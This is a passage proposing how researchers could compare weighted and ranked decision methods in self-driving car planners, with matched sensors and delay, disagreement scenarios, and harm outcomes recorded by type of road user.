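To settle the dispute, researchers would have to run weighted and ranked planners through the same scenarios and publish the results for each kind of harm. Both planners should have the same sensors, predictions and candidate paths, so that only the method of choosing differs. They should also be adjusted to cause the same average delay. Otherwise, one might look safer just because it was slower.

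The scenarios should include many in which the methods are likely to disagree, because ordinary traffic alone would produce too few. One path might carry a slightly higher risk to a cyclist, for example, and the other a lot of property damage. The results should list deaths and injuries by type of road user, property damage, illegal manoeuvres, and aggressive conduct such as leaving short gaps or forcing others to brake. For each crash, they should also record whether the car had been driving carefully and whether it stopped afterwards.

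The researchers should tune the weights on one set of scenarios and test them on another. If some fixed set of weights matched the ranked planner in every category, the two planners would differ only in how they are described, as defenders of a single scale claim. If the weighted planner matched the ranked one on total harm but caused more injuries to cyclists and less damage to fences, separate categories would have changed who got hurt.
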